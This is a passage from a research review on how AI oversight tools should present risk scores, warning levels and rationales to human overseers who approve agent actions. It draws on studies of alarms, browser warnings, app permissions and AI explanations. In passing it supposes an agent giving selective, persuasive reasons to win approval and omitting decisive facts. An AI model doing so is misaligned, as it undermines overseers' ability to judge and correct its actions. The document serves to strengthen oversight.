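| 30% | 60% | $963 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,138 | $1,042 | $997 |

People given only the temperature forecast incurred costs of $1,084. Reducing false alarms helped slightly, up to a point, but adding the probability helped more, saving between $39 and $59 a night at every level. At the correct threshold of 20%, adding the probability cut the avoidable cost from $130 to $71.

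In the last row, always following the aid that warned only at 40% or above would have cost $1,138 a night. People who saw only its advice did about $96 better because they sometimes ignored it, but ignoring advice cost people money when the advice was good.

Participants' trust ratings were a poor guide to which aid was better. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the aid that warned from 40% an average rating of 2.76, slightly higher than the 2.63 for the aid with the correct threshold. A firm that chose the oversight tool its overseers trusted most could end up with the one that misses more.

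No group in this experiment saw the probability without advice, so the results can't show whether the advice had any effect beyond that of the number. In *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, Joslyn (2021) concludes from this line of research that numbers help people tell when they need to take precautions, and that the benefit doesn't depend on higher education. She adds that the numbers have to suit the decision people are making.

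False alarms would be a much bigger problem for overseers, because perhaps one agent action in 1,000 is harmful, whereas it froze on 18 of the 60 nights in this experiment. If the overseer's threshold is 2%, a tool should flag actions with a calibrated score of exactly 2%, even though 98 out of 100 of them are harmless. The overseer could then think the tool is wrong nearly every time, even when its advice is correct. One attempt to deal with this is to grade warnings by urgency. Another is to show the 2%, so that the overseer expects most of the warnings to be false.

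### Predictions of violence

Psychiatrists and psychologists often have to predict whether a patient or defendant will become violent, and someone then decides whether to release that person. The prediction can be a probability, a category such as "high risk", or a list of risk factors with suggestions for managing them. These three formats are the closest parallel to an AI oversight tool's score, verdict and reason.

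Monahan and Steadman (1996), in *Violent Storms and Violent People*, suggested learning from weather forecasters, who use percentages for ordinary rain but issue a "watch" or a "warning" for rare and dangerous storms. They proposed categories of violence risk, each with an instruction, such as to gather more information and monitor the person more closely, or to take preventive action at once. For the old drafts, this might be "moderate risk: copy the folder before deleting it". Unlike "block", such a message gives the overseer a way to reduce the harm and still let the agent finish its work. The paper did not include an experiment testing whether people decide better with these categories.

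Heilbrun and colleagues surveyed 55 psychiatrists and psychologists for *Risk communication* (1999), and only one reported using numerical probabilities to communicate risk. For *Expert Approaches to Communicating Violence Risk* (2000), Heilbrun and colleagues asked 71 experts to rate six ways of reporting the risk in eight cases. The experts most valued messages that named the person's risk factors and specified how to reduce the risk. An oversight tool could do the same with a message such as "a colleague opened this folder yesterday, so ask her or make a copy first".

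Those ratings come from the people who write such reports, and readers may disagree. Mandel and Irwin describe several earlier studies in which senders on average preferred to give probabilities in words, while receivers preferred to get them in numbers. These preferences don't show which form leads to better decisions.

Few experiments have tested how people interpret and act on messages about violence risk. *Communicating violence risk*, a University of Alabama study of judges who commit patients to hospital, counted only four earlier ones.

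*Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) is the best known of the four. Clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read that "20 out of 100 patients" would be violent than if they read that violence was "20% likely". *Communicating Violence Risk* (Monahan and colleagues, 2002) explains that people may find it easier to picture 20 violent patients than a probability of 20%.

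The two messages give the same probability, so the wording alone changed the decisions, though not necessarily for the better. Whether a patient with a 20% risk should stay in hospital depends on how bad the violence would be and how bad it is to detain someone needlessly, and the wording affects neither. Frequencies may just have made the clinicians more cautious.

In the road-salting experiment, by contrast, people made similar decisions whether they were shown frequencies or percentages. LeClerc suggests that people may already think of a chance of frost as a share of similar nights in the past. The students also saw the outcome of every choice, which may have given them a sense of what 20% means. Overseers never see what would have happened if they had approved the deletions they refuse, and they may not see the outcomes of those they approve, so they may be more like the clinicians.

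Research on jurors offers some support for combining forms of risk reporting. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* (2019) tested how several forms of expert testimony affected 155 former jurors' views of a hypothetical defendant. According to Palo Alto University's summary of the study, *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, experts should give a numerical estimate of the risk along with a plan for managing it, so that jurors don't overestimate the risk.

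*Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* directly compares numbers, ordered categories and management-oriented messages, so it is the closest match to the question about oversight tools. But it measures how risky and dangerous people think the defendant is, while an overseer needs a message that makes actions look risky when they are.

### 7% of what?

A percentage is a share of some group of cases, known as its reference class. "7% chance of destroying wanted files" doesn't name one, so an overseer could understand it in at least three ways:

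- Somebody wants 7% of the files in this folder.
- 7% of all the agent's deletions destroy something that somebody wants.
- 7% of the deletions with this score destroy something that somebody wants.

Only the last reading is correct for a calibrated score. The first misreading would be serious, because deleting the folder is certain to do harm if somebody wants 7% of the files in it.

The score can be written as a frequency: "Of every 100 deletions that get this score, about 7 destroy files that somebody wants." This rules out the first two readings but doesn't explain what such deletions have in common, just as LeClerc's phrase "days like this" doesn't explain what the days have in common. The tool could explain this by naming a more specific class. Perhaps 1 in 200 of the firm's deletions destroys wanted files, but 3 in 100 of those outside the project folder do, and 7 in 100 of those outside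 the folder that also involve recently opened files. All three figures can apply to the deletion of the old drafts. The narrowest class is the most relevant, but its figure is the least certain because the firm will have the fewest past cases of it.

Naming the class also gives the overseer a reason. An overseer who reads "7 in 100 deletions of recently opened files outside the project folder" knows that the score already accounts for the file's location and recent use, and won't count either twice. The tool should use this wording only if it has counted such cases. If the 7% is a language model's guess, "7 in 100" suggests a record of past deletions that doesn't exist.

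Frequencies may be most useful when the overseer has to combine a score with other information. Natural frequencies are counts that start from a whole group of cases and divide it up step by step, so that the base rate stays visible. Suppose the tool gives 1,000 deletions a score of 7% without knowing whether anyone has opened the folders recently:

1. Of the 1,000 deletions, 70 are harmful and 930 are harmless.
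2. A colleague had opened the folder the day before in 35 of the 70 harmful cases and 93 of the 930 harmless ones.
3. That makes 128 deletions of folders that a colleague had just opened, of which 35, or 27%, are harmful.

This method gives the same answer as converting 7% to odds and multiplying by five, but it takes only counting and one division. The shorter message "7 in 100" leaves out the counts in the second step, so it doesn't help with this calculation any more than "7%" does.

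An overseer might work through these counts for one important folder, but is unlikely to do so for 200 prompts a day. If the tool can read the access log, it could do the calculation itself and report "27%, given that a colleague opened the folder yesterday".

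## Experiments on alarms, security warnings and app permissions

An overseer with other work to do may look up only when the oversight tool warns them, much as a control-room operator relies on an alarm. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which means not checking when it is silent. On the shared drive, an overseer complies by refusing a deletion the tool has flagged, and relies on the tool by letting unflagged deletions through without looking at them.

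### What false alarms and misses do

In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance and misses should reduce only reliance. If a tool flags many harmless deletions but never misses a harmful one, its warnings are weak evidence of harm, but users can be sure that any deletion it doesn't flag is harmless.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people behave this way. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. They were to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a fault that occurred in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The researchers told participants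 which kind of mistake to expect.

Misses had roughly the effect the theory predicts. People whose alarm missed most faults responded every time it sounded, and they watched the gauge closely enough to catch 95% of the faults it missed. False alarms harmed performance more broadly. People whose alarm gave many false alarms tracked the target worse than those with the perfect alarm, even while the alarm was silent, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge unnecessarily. They were also worse at telling faults from normal readings than people with no alarm.

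Most warnings from oversight tools will be false, so an overseer who reacted like these students would lose time on unflagged actions as well as flagged ones. Misses may be more dangerous for overseers than for the students, because the students learned after every trial whether they had been right. A firm may not notice for months that an agent has deleted a file somebody wanted, and until then the overseer has no reason to rely on the tool any less.

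### Alarms with more than two levels

A likelihood alarm is a verdict with several levels of warning, such as yellow for a possible problem and red for a probable one. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988 with only four people, who tracked a target while monitoring a display of four numbers. They concluded that likelihood alarms can help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load.

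*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) reports a larger test in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students ordered chemicals while an automatic system inspected 100 containers, 30 of which were faulty. The students had only the system's signal to help them decide whether to repair each container. All three versions of the system flagged the same 68 containers and differed only in how they graded them.

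| System | Signal | Share of these containers that were faulty | Containers repaired, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two alarm levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three alarm levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Each added alarm level reduced the number of wrong decisions. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs, and the number of faulty containers left unrepaired did not differ significantly. The students couldn't tell apart containers with the same signal, so the figures in the table imply about 22 needless repairs with one alarm level, 10 with two and 9 with three, and about 14, 12 and 10 unrepaired faulty containers.

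The students were right to ignore most yellow warnings, because they lost two points for either kind of mistake, which put the threshold for a repair at 50%. An overseer of the shared drive who has no backup has a threshold of 2%, and so should refuse a deletion with an 18% chance of harm. If this overseer ignored 33 of 34 such warnings, as the students did, about six of the deletions would be harmful and roughly 290 hours would be lost. Refusing all 33 deletions would waste only about 27 hours. People may take the lowest level of warning to mean "probably fine", which is a mistake when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

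Likelihood alarms may be more useful when people can check before they act. Wiczorek and Manzey had earlier run a similar experiment in which some participants could open a picture that showed whether a container was faulty. With a single alarm level, these participants checked 92% of the alarms. With two levels, they checked 92% of the yellow warnings but only 37% of the red ones, and repaired the rest of the red ones immediately. Both groups made equally few mistakes, but the group with two levels got more of their other work done. The check in this experiment was quick and always gave the right answer, whereas finding out whether anyone needs an old folder is rarely both quick and certain.

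People don't always use all the levels. In the 2014 experiment, participants with three alarm levels treated yellow almost like green and mostly acted on amber and red. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that these participants were using the system as a simple alarm with a higher threshold. The laboratory later tested this on 60 students by adding a simple alarm that sounded only for containers in the amber and red range. That alarm did not sound for about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, but the students who used it still missed fewer faults than any other group because they followed it consistently. Most students with three alarm levels again ignored the lowest.

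Graded alerts don't always solve the problems caused by frequent alarms. In Colcombe's four experiments with a cockpit display of nearby air traffic, alarms with a low threshold made people worse at their other tasks, and adding an alert level did not reduce that effect.

These results suggest that a tool should have only as many warning levels as the overseer has possible responses. An overseer can approve an action, check it or refuse it, so three levels, including no warning, may be enough. For the old drafts without a backup, a half-hour check is worthwhile when the probability of harm is between about 1% and 50%. A tool could show no warning below 1%, "check first" from 1% to 50%, and "refuse" above 50%.

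### Browser warnings

Browser security warnings, like approval prompts, interrupt people who are trying to do something else. A browser shows a warning if it suspects that a site will install malicious software (malware) or steal passwords (phishing), or if it can't confirm that the connection is secure. The user can leave or click through to the site.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured responses to more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

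| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7% | 23% |
| Phishing | 9% | 18% |
| Insecure connection | 33% | 70% |

Malware and phishing warnings were nearly always correct, while many connection warnings were false alarms caused by badly configured websites. People may have learned that connection warnings were less reliable. But accuracy can't easily explain why Chrome users ignored connection warnings twice as often as Firefox users.

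Part of the gap may come from how the browsers handled repeat visits. Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning every time. Someone who turned back from one site and visited a second site nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues also tested six warning designs in Chrome, over 130,754 warnings, and found that design accounted for between a third and a half of the difference between the browsers.

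Where the reason appears seems to matter too. Chrome showed the specific fault in the warning's main text, and users clicked through 82% of warnings about an untrusted issuer (the organisation that vouches for a site's identity) but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. Firefox showed the fault in a dialog that appeared after the user had decided to proceed, and 87% of users confirmed their choice for an untrusted issuer and 81% for an expired certificate. The two faults may occur on different kinds of site, so the comparison isn't a clean test. Few people go looking for a reason. Chrome's users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of connection warnings, and no Firefox user in the sample opened "Technical Details". If an oversight tool put a reason such as "a colleague opened this folder yesterday" behind a link, most people would probably never see it.

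### Understanding a warning and acting on it

In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) tried to rewrite Chrome's connection warning so that people would understand it or, failing that, leave the site. The old text referred to a certificate from an entity the computer's operating system did not trust. The new text began "Your connection is not private" and warned that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords or credit card details.

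The researchers also changed the layout. The old warning gave the two choices equal prominence, while the new one had a bright blue button for leaving and hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced". They call this "opinionated design" because the layout promotes one choice even to people who don't read the text. A field experiment with more than 4,000 warnings in each condition measured the effects of the text and the layout separately.

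| Text | Layout | Warnings after which users stayed away from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new text barely changed what people did, while the new layout nearly doubled the share who stayed away.

Short surveys measured understanding and collected 7,537 answers. One question asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might catch malware or have a hacker read the email, which is the correct answer. The new text raised the share who answered correctly from 38% to 49%, still no better than guessing. Another question asked what a hacker could see if someone ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either text, only 18% chose "bank statements", and most chose "all of the above".

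Better wording therefore improved understanding slightly but didn't change behaviour. Recommending a choice changed behaviour, but there was no sign that it helped people understand more. The surveys displayed every text in the same plain layout, so they can't show whether the new layout affected understanding. Improving understanding doesn't have to conflict with changing behaviour. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* describes a Firefox redesign intended to do both, with plainer language and a section headed "What can you do about it?", and reports that the redesign met its goals.

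Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks, so the increase in people staying away may not mean they made better decisions. The layout may have driven them away from safe and dangerous sites equally. An approval prompt with a bright "Refuse" button could likewise increase refusals of harmful and harmless actions by the same proportion, in which case it would help only when the share of flagged actions that are harmful is above the overseer's threshold.

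### Ratings and reasons for app permissions

Phone apps need permission to use things like the camera, contact list or location. Granting that permission is perhaps the closest older parallel to approving an agent's actions, because a person has to decide on a software request they may not understand.

Android, Google's phone system, used to show a list of permissions before a user installed an app. In *Effective Risk Communication for Android Apps*, Gates, Chen and colleagues write that most users did not understand or consider these lists. The researchers gave each app a summary risk score and found in three studies that it significantly improved people's choice of apps and could make them more curious about security. In *Effective risk communication for end users*, Chen, Gates, Li and Proctor found that the information worked better when presented as a safety rating than as a risk rating.

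These studies support using a score rather than a list of technical facts, but choosing an app is easier than approving an action. Someone comparing two similar apps only needs to know which is safer, so a score that ranks apps correctly is enough. An overseer usually has one action to accept or refuse and needs to know whether its risk is above a threshold, which they can't tell from a safety rating of 4 out of 5.

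The same research project also worked on a middle level of detail, with separate ratings for privacy, financial loss and phone stability. A tool that watches agents could likewise rate the risks of data loss and data leaks separately. An overseer could then see that a backup would reduce the risk from a deletion but not from an upload of customer records.

Newer versions of Android ask for a permission while the app is running, and the app's developer can add a reason, such as needing the camera to scan a receipt. Elbitar, Schilling and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation Beats Context*, tested timing and reasons in an online experiment with 473 participants. Reasons affected people's decisions more when they appeared upfront, and the timing of a request mattered less if it came with a reason. This may be because a reason partly replaces the context that people would otherwise get from using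 the app. If so, reasons should be most useful to overseers who haven't been following an AI agent's work.

Reasons seem to make people more willing to agree to requests. In a 30-day field study, Android users refused permission requests about half as often when the app gave an explanation. They were more than twice as likely to refuse a request they hadn't expected as one they had. The researchers controlled for other factors, but apps that explain their requests may also make more reasonable ones, which could account for some of the effect of explanations.

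A lower refusal rate is good for developers, but it isn't evidence of better decisions. People may have refused less often because they learned why a request was justified, or because any explanation would have reassured them. As *The Power of Words* points out, developers are free to phrase these reasons as they like, and they want the user to agree. An agent that requests approval is in the same position. It might explain that deleting the old drafts is "needed to finish tidying the drive", which is true but doesn't help the overseer judge whether anyone wants the drafts.

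These findings don't establish whether poor reasons raise approvals as much as good ones. A direct test would attach accurate reasons to some requests and empty or false ones to others, include requests that people ought to refuse, and count both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. If empty reasons had as much effect as accurate ones, overseers would be safer with a prompt that left out the agent's explanation and gave only facts that separate software had checked.

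### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. It differs from the distrust that false alarms cause, because an overseer could stop reading prompts even if all of them were accurate.

Akhawe and Felt found signs of habituation in how quickly Chrome users clicked through connection warnings. Untrusted issuers caused 56% of the warnings, and about half of the clicks through them came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates caused only 18%, and about half of the clicks through those warnings came within 2.7 seconds. Users also clicked through the more common warning more often. This pattern is consistent with habituation, though people might also have had good reason to worry less about the more common fault. Across all connection warnings, nearly half of the people who clicked through did so within 1.5 seconds, which is enough time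 to recognise a prompt but hardly enough to read a file path and a cited rule.

When Google released the redesigned Chrome warning, the share of warnings that ordinary users heeded rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% about four months later. But most users saw no more than one such warning a month, so the result doesn't show that a striking layout would still work on someone who sees hundreds of approval prompts in a single coding session.

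Making a warning harder to dismiss has had mixed results. Felt and colleagues cite earlier research in which extra steps increased the share of people who heeded browser warnings by 2–15%, and small obstacles led to better decisions about installing software. Akhawe and Felt were more sceptical of extra steps. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's users bypassed theirs more often. About 85% of the people who reached the last dialog of Firefox's connection warning confirmed. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may decide once and then click whatever is necessary. If so, people who saw "Are you sure?" after every approval would soon confirm out of habit.

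One recommendation is to show fewer warnings. A browser can do this by remembering which sites a user has accepted. Users of an AI agent can reduce warnings by granting it standing permissions, but these have to be narrow, such as permission to delete only files that software can regenerate.

Designers could also make prompts look less alike, for example by starting each one with the fact that matters most for that action. Neither browser study tested whether this slows habituation. The differences between Chrome's error types suggest that some users notice specific information in the main text, but those users weren't seeing 200 warnings a day.

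## Experiments on AI advice shown with confidence or explanations

An overseer who does read a prompt still has to decide how far to trust it. Researchers have studied this in other settings by asking people to make a judgement, showing them an AI's answer and varying what comes with it. Some participants see only the answer, which is like a verdict, while others also see the AI's confidence or an explanation. Hardly any of these experiments involve AI agents, but most include cases where the AI is wrong, so researchers can measure overreliance.

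### Confidence and explanations on the same task

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested both confidence and explanations on one task. Participants read eight facts about a person from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Beside each fact, they saw how many out of ten people with that characteristic earned more than $50,000. The researchers added these figures so that participants would do about as well as the AI model.

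In the first experiment, half of the 72 participants saw the model's confidence, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. They relied on the model more when its confidence was higher, even when they had to decide whether to leave the case to it without seeing its prediction. But seeing the confidence did not make their final predictions significantly more accurate.

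In a second experiment, people saw how much each fact had contributed to the model's prediction. The researchers expected people to realise that the model was unsure when no fact stood out, but the explanations had no noticeable effect on when people trusted it.

Knowing when an AI is unsure helps people only if they can do better than the AI on the same cases. If the model is right 60% of the time when it states 60% confidence, and people working alone are right on about 60% of those cases, overruling it gains nothing on average. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their participants lacked the separate knowledge needed to correct the model's mistakes. The first experiment had only nine people in each of its eight versions, so the researchers could also have missed a modest improvement.

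The scores could not have helped much in this task anyway. Participants gained 5 cents for a right answer and lost 2 cents for a wrong one, whichever mistake they made, so the right threshold was 50%, which the model's verdict already used. A score is much more useful to an overseer who would lose 49 hours by approving a harmful deletion and one hour by refusing a harmless one, because that overseer should refuse whenever the risk of harm is above 2%.

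### The dispute over explanations and overreliance

By 2020 many experiments seemed to show that explanations improved people's decisions, but in every experiment that *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed, the AI did better alone than people did with its help. In one on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the AI 75% and the AI alone 87%. Anything that made people agree with such an AI more often, even an explanation with no content, would have improved their results.

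Bansal and colleagues used AI systems that were about as accurate as the participants. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations to the AI's confidence did not significantly improve their performance. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

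This can look like an improvement. Suppose, as a made-up example, that people choose between two answers, and accept 80% of an AI's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Explanations raise both figures by 10 percentage points. If the AI is right half the time, people's accuracy stays at 65%. If it is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises from 74% to 80%, even though they miss more of its mistakes. An oversight tool's "allow" is nearly always right because harmful actions are rare, so persuasive reasons could raise both an overseer's accuracy and the share of unsafe actions they approve.

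In a pilot experiment with 150 people, participants could easily stop reading too soon when the AI highlighted only the words that supported its own answer. One beer review, for example, opened with praise but ended with criticism. Highlighting the evidence for the other answer as well, in a second colour, made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but overall accuracy was better with the one-sided highlights. In the main experiments, Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining both answers only when the AI was unsure, and this did not significantly improve decisions either.

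Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues replied in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain, much as in the earlier model of checking effort, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier. They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with an AI's help. In easy mazes, people could check the answer without an explanation, so adding one made little difference. In hard mazes, explanations that were easy to follow reduced overreliance. A larger reward for getting the answer right also reduced it.

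The two groups used different kinds of explanation, which may account for much of their disagreement. Highlighted words show what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether it is positive. A path drawn through a maze lets the reader check the answer directly. For the old drafts, "high risk because of the folder's location and file dates" is more like the highlighted words, since it gives only the factors that influenced the AI. The reader could check "Maria opened contract-draft.docx at 16:10 yesterday" by following a link to the access log, which makes it more like the path.

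### Explanations that language models write

Language models can now explain their answers in fluent prose, as an oversight tool does when it gives a free-text rationale. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first tested explanations on visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty-seven participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation of it, and could change their own answer after each. The explanation was either text from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

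| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident. The explanation, which always came last, did not improve accuracy but raised confidence slightly, and some of that rise may have come from looking at the same puzzle a third time. An older experiment, *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), provided no evidence that explanations made people more confident than the AI's answer alone did.

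Cohen and colleagues then compared different kinds of help, giving each to a separate group of 20 people. One experiment used more of the visual puzzles and another used LSAT questions. The AI was right on six out of ten questions in both. The table includes the main groups that got the AI's answer.

| Task | Added to the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
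|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Probability of each option | 76% | 38% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles | AI's explanation | 84% | 16% | 57.0% |
| LSAT | Nothing | 63% | 28% | 48.5% |
| LSAT | Probability of each option | 55% | 35% | 47.0% |
| LSAT | Expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 55.5% |
| LSAT | AI's explanation | 89% | 48% | 72.5% |

On the puzzles, the differences between kinds of help were not statistically significant. The explanations and the probabilities also came from different AI models, whose mistakes may not have been equally easy to spot. On the LSAT questions, the AI's explanations were clearly best. They were the only kind of help that let people score higher than the AI's 60%, and they helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. This result counts against the general claim that explanations only make people more trusting.

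The contrast could arise because some explanations are easier to check. A reader can compare each step of an argument about an LSAT question with the text of the question, whereas a written description of a visual pattern is hard to follow. But readers could also have checked the expert's explanations, which helped much less. Participants rated the AI's explanations as clearer, so an explanation may have to be both checkable and easy to read. Even with the best help, people left more than half of the AI's wrong answers uncorrected.

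An overseer's job is easier in one respect than that of the people in these experiments, who had to find the right answer among several to correct a wrong one. An overseer who distrusts an "allow" can just refuse. But the AI in the experiments was wrong in 40% of cases, often enough to keep people alert. An overseer who had seen a thousand correct reports in a row might read the next rationale far less critically.

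*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe et al., 2026) tested whether the tone of an explanation matters. The 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either income or whether a student would pass a course. All saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67–76% of cases. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw the model's explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

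Neither the presence nor the tone of an explanation significantly changed people's accuracy. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and much of the increase seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations slowed people down but didn't make them follow the AI any more than the neutral ones did, perhaps because the exaggerated language put them off. Writing explanations in a neutral tone may therefore not keep overseers from relying too much on the AI.

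These explanations were of little use to a careful reader, because the model used the same table that participants saw. An explanation could mention a student's absences, for example, but those were already on the screen. In the house-price experiment by Guo and colleagues, described earlier, explanations helped only when they drew attention to information that people lacked.

### Explanations that point to evidence

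Expert quiz players may resemble skilled overseers more closely than people recruited online do. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems. On some questions, a team agreed on its own answer, then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of two AIs before deciding on a final answer.

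In one case, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and they correctly answered nitrogen. One AI gave the same answer with 87% confidence, while the other answered carbon with 93%. Whenever players and an AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to decide who was right worked little better than a coin toss. Uncalibrated scores like these give overseers little help with disagreements, which is where they need it.

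Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. The AIs wrote their own explanations, so the effect may have arisen because better systems cited more clues. Coherent reasoning was a sign that an AI was right, but players' trust depended more on quotations and on words that resembled the question. A rationale that quotes rule 4 and the folder's full path might likewise look well founded even if it omits the exception that permits the deletion.

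Teams also improved with practice, and the share of these questions they got wrong fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. This was probably partly because they kept finding out which AIs had been right, which is feedback an overseer rarely gets.

An AI tool can give reasons for its uncertainty instead of arguing for a verdict. Sun's (2026) *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes work on explaining why a fact-checking model is uncertain, for example because two pieces of evidence conflict. An oversight tool could do the same for the old drafts: "The owner archived this folder last month, but a colleague opened it yesterday." The overseer would learn what to find out without being pushed towards either decision. Sun also distinguishes explanations that seem plausible from useful ones, which help people reach their goals. An experiment would still have to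 test whether a message like this is useful by comparing it with a one-sided rationale and with a score.

### Recommendations and flags

An AI tool can present its verdict as an instruction, or as a finding that leaves the decision to the user. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues compared these approaches in *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making* (2022). They asked 954 people, including 438 clinicians, to read summaries of calls about men in mental health emergencies and choose between sending medical help and calling the police. They told participants to call the police only if there was a risk of violence. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion, and built an AI biased against Black and Muslim men.

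Without the AI, participants' decisions showed no bias against Black or Muslim men. When the biased AI recommended what to do, both clinicians and other participants called the police more often for these men. When the same AI only flagged a call for risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased.

For an oversight tool, this suggests that a flag such as "possible data loss" may be safer than a recommendation such as "refuse" when the tool makes systematic mistakes. With the flag, the overseer still has to decide whether the possible loss is serious enough to justify refusing. But people in the experiment may have kept their unbiased judgement by ignoring the flags, in which case they would also ignore accurate flags and lose the benefit of them. The experiment can't settle this, because its AI was biased by design. In LeClerc's road-salting experiment, people also made poor use of recommendations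 from an aid with exactly the right threshold, and numbers worked better.

In the emergency experiment, a clinician would also have had to compare many recommendations to notice that the AI treated similar men differently. An overseer would find it just as hard to notice that a tool overstates the risk of one team's deletions, and neither a verdict nor a plausible reason would reveal this bias.

### Averages over many experiments

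*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to fall short of that better performer on decision tasks, while content creation tasks looked more promising. Showing the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference to how well the combination did.

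That finding is a good reason to doubt that adding a score or a rationale will by itself improve oversight, but it is weaker evidence that neither can help. If explanations help on LSAT questions but not on visual puzzles, the average effect across both will be small. The experiments also differed in many ways besides the form of the advice, and they predate the best current language models.

Comparing a person's decisions with those of the AI alone may also be too strict a test for oversight, though it suits medical diagnosis. If the AI's judgement is all that matters, a person who does worse than the AI alone should hand over the decision. But in the shared drive case, only the user knows whether they consented to the deletion, so the tool may be unable to decide alone, however accurate it is.

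Some comparisons favour confidence over explanations. Marusich and colleagues cite two of their earlier experiments, on tasks like their recent one, in which information about an AI's uncertainty improved people's decisions compared with its prediction alone, but explanations did not. But in Cohen's LSAT experiment, people who saw probabilities did worse than if they had copied the AI every time, because they rejected 45% of its right answers.

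### Reasons that persuade

A reason can change an overseer's mind by supplying a relevant fact or just by sounding convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked people to read a language model's explanations and estimate how likely its answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

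Steyvers and colleagues reduced the problem by rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, using more tentative language when confidence was low. An oversight tool could do the same with its rationales, pairing a low score with "Someone may still need these drafts, but I found little evidence either way" and a high score with a firm statement. The wording can only be as accurate as the score, and words such as "may" are ambiguous, as described earlier, so the tool should also print the score.

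Length may matter because it lets an AI present more information. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters, even when the debaters had chosen the topic and researched it in advance. The systems were nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI only if it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did.

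These conversations tested whether an AI could change people's opinions, and more information is often a good reason to change one's mind. An overseer has the narrower problem of judging whether a particular action, such as a deletion, is safe. A tool or agent can give five true reasons why the deletion is safe faster than a person can check one, and it may leave out the decisive fact. A short rationale that gives the most important fact on each side would be easier to check and harder to hide things in.

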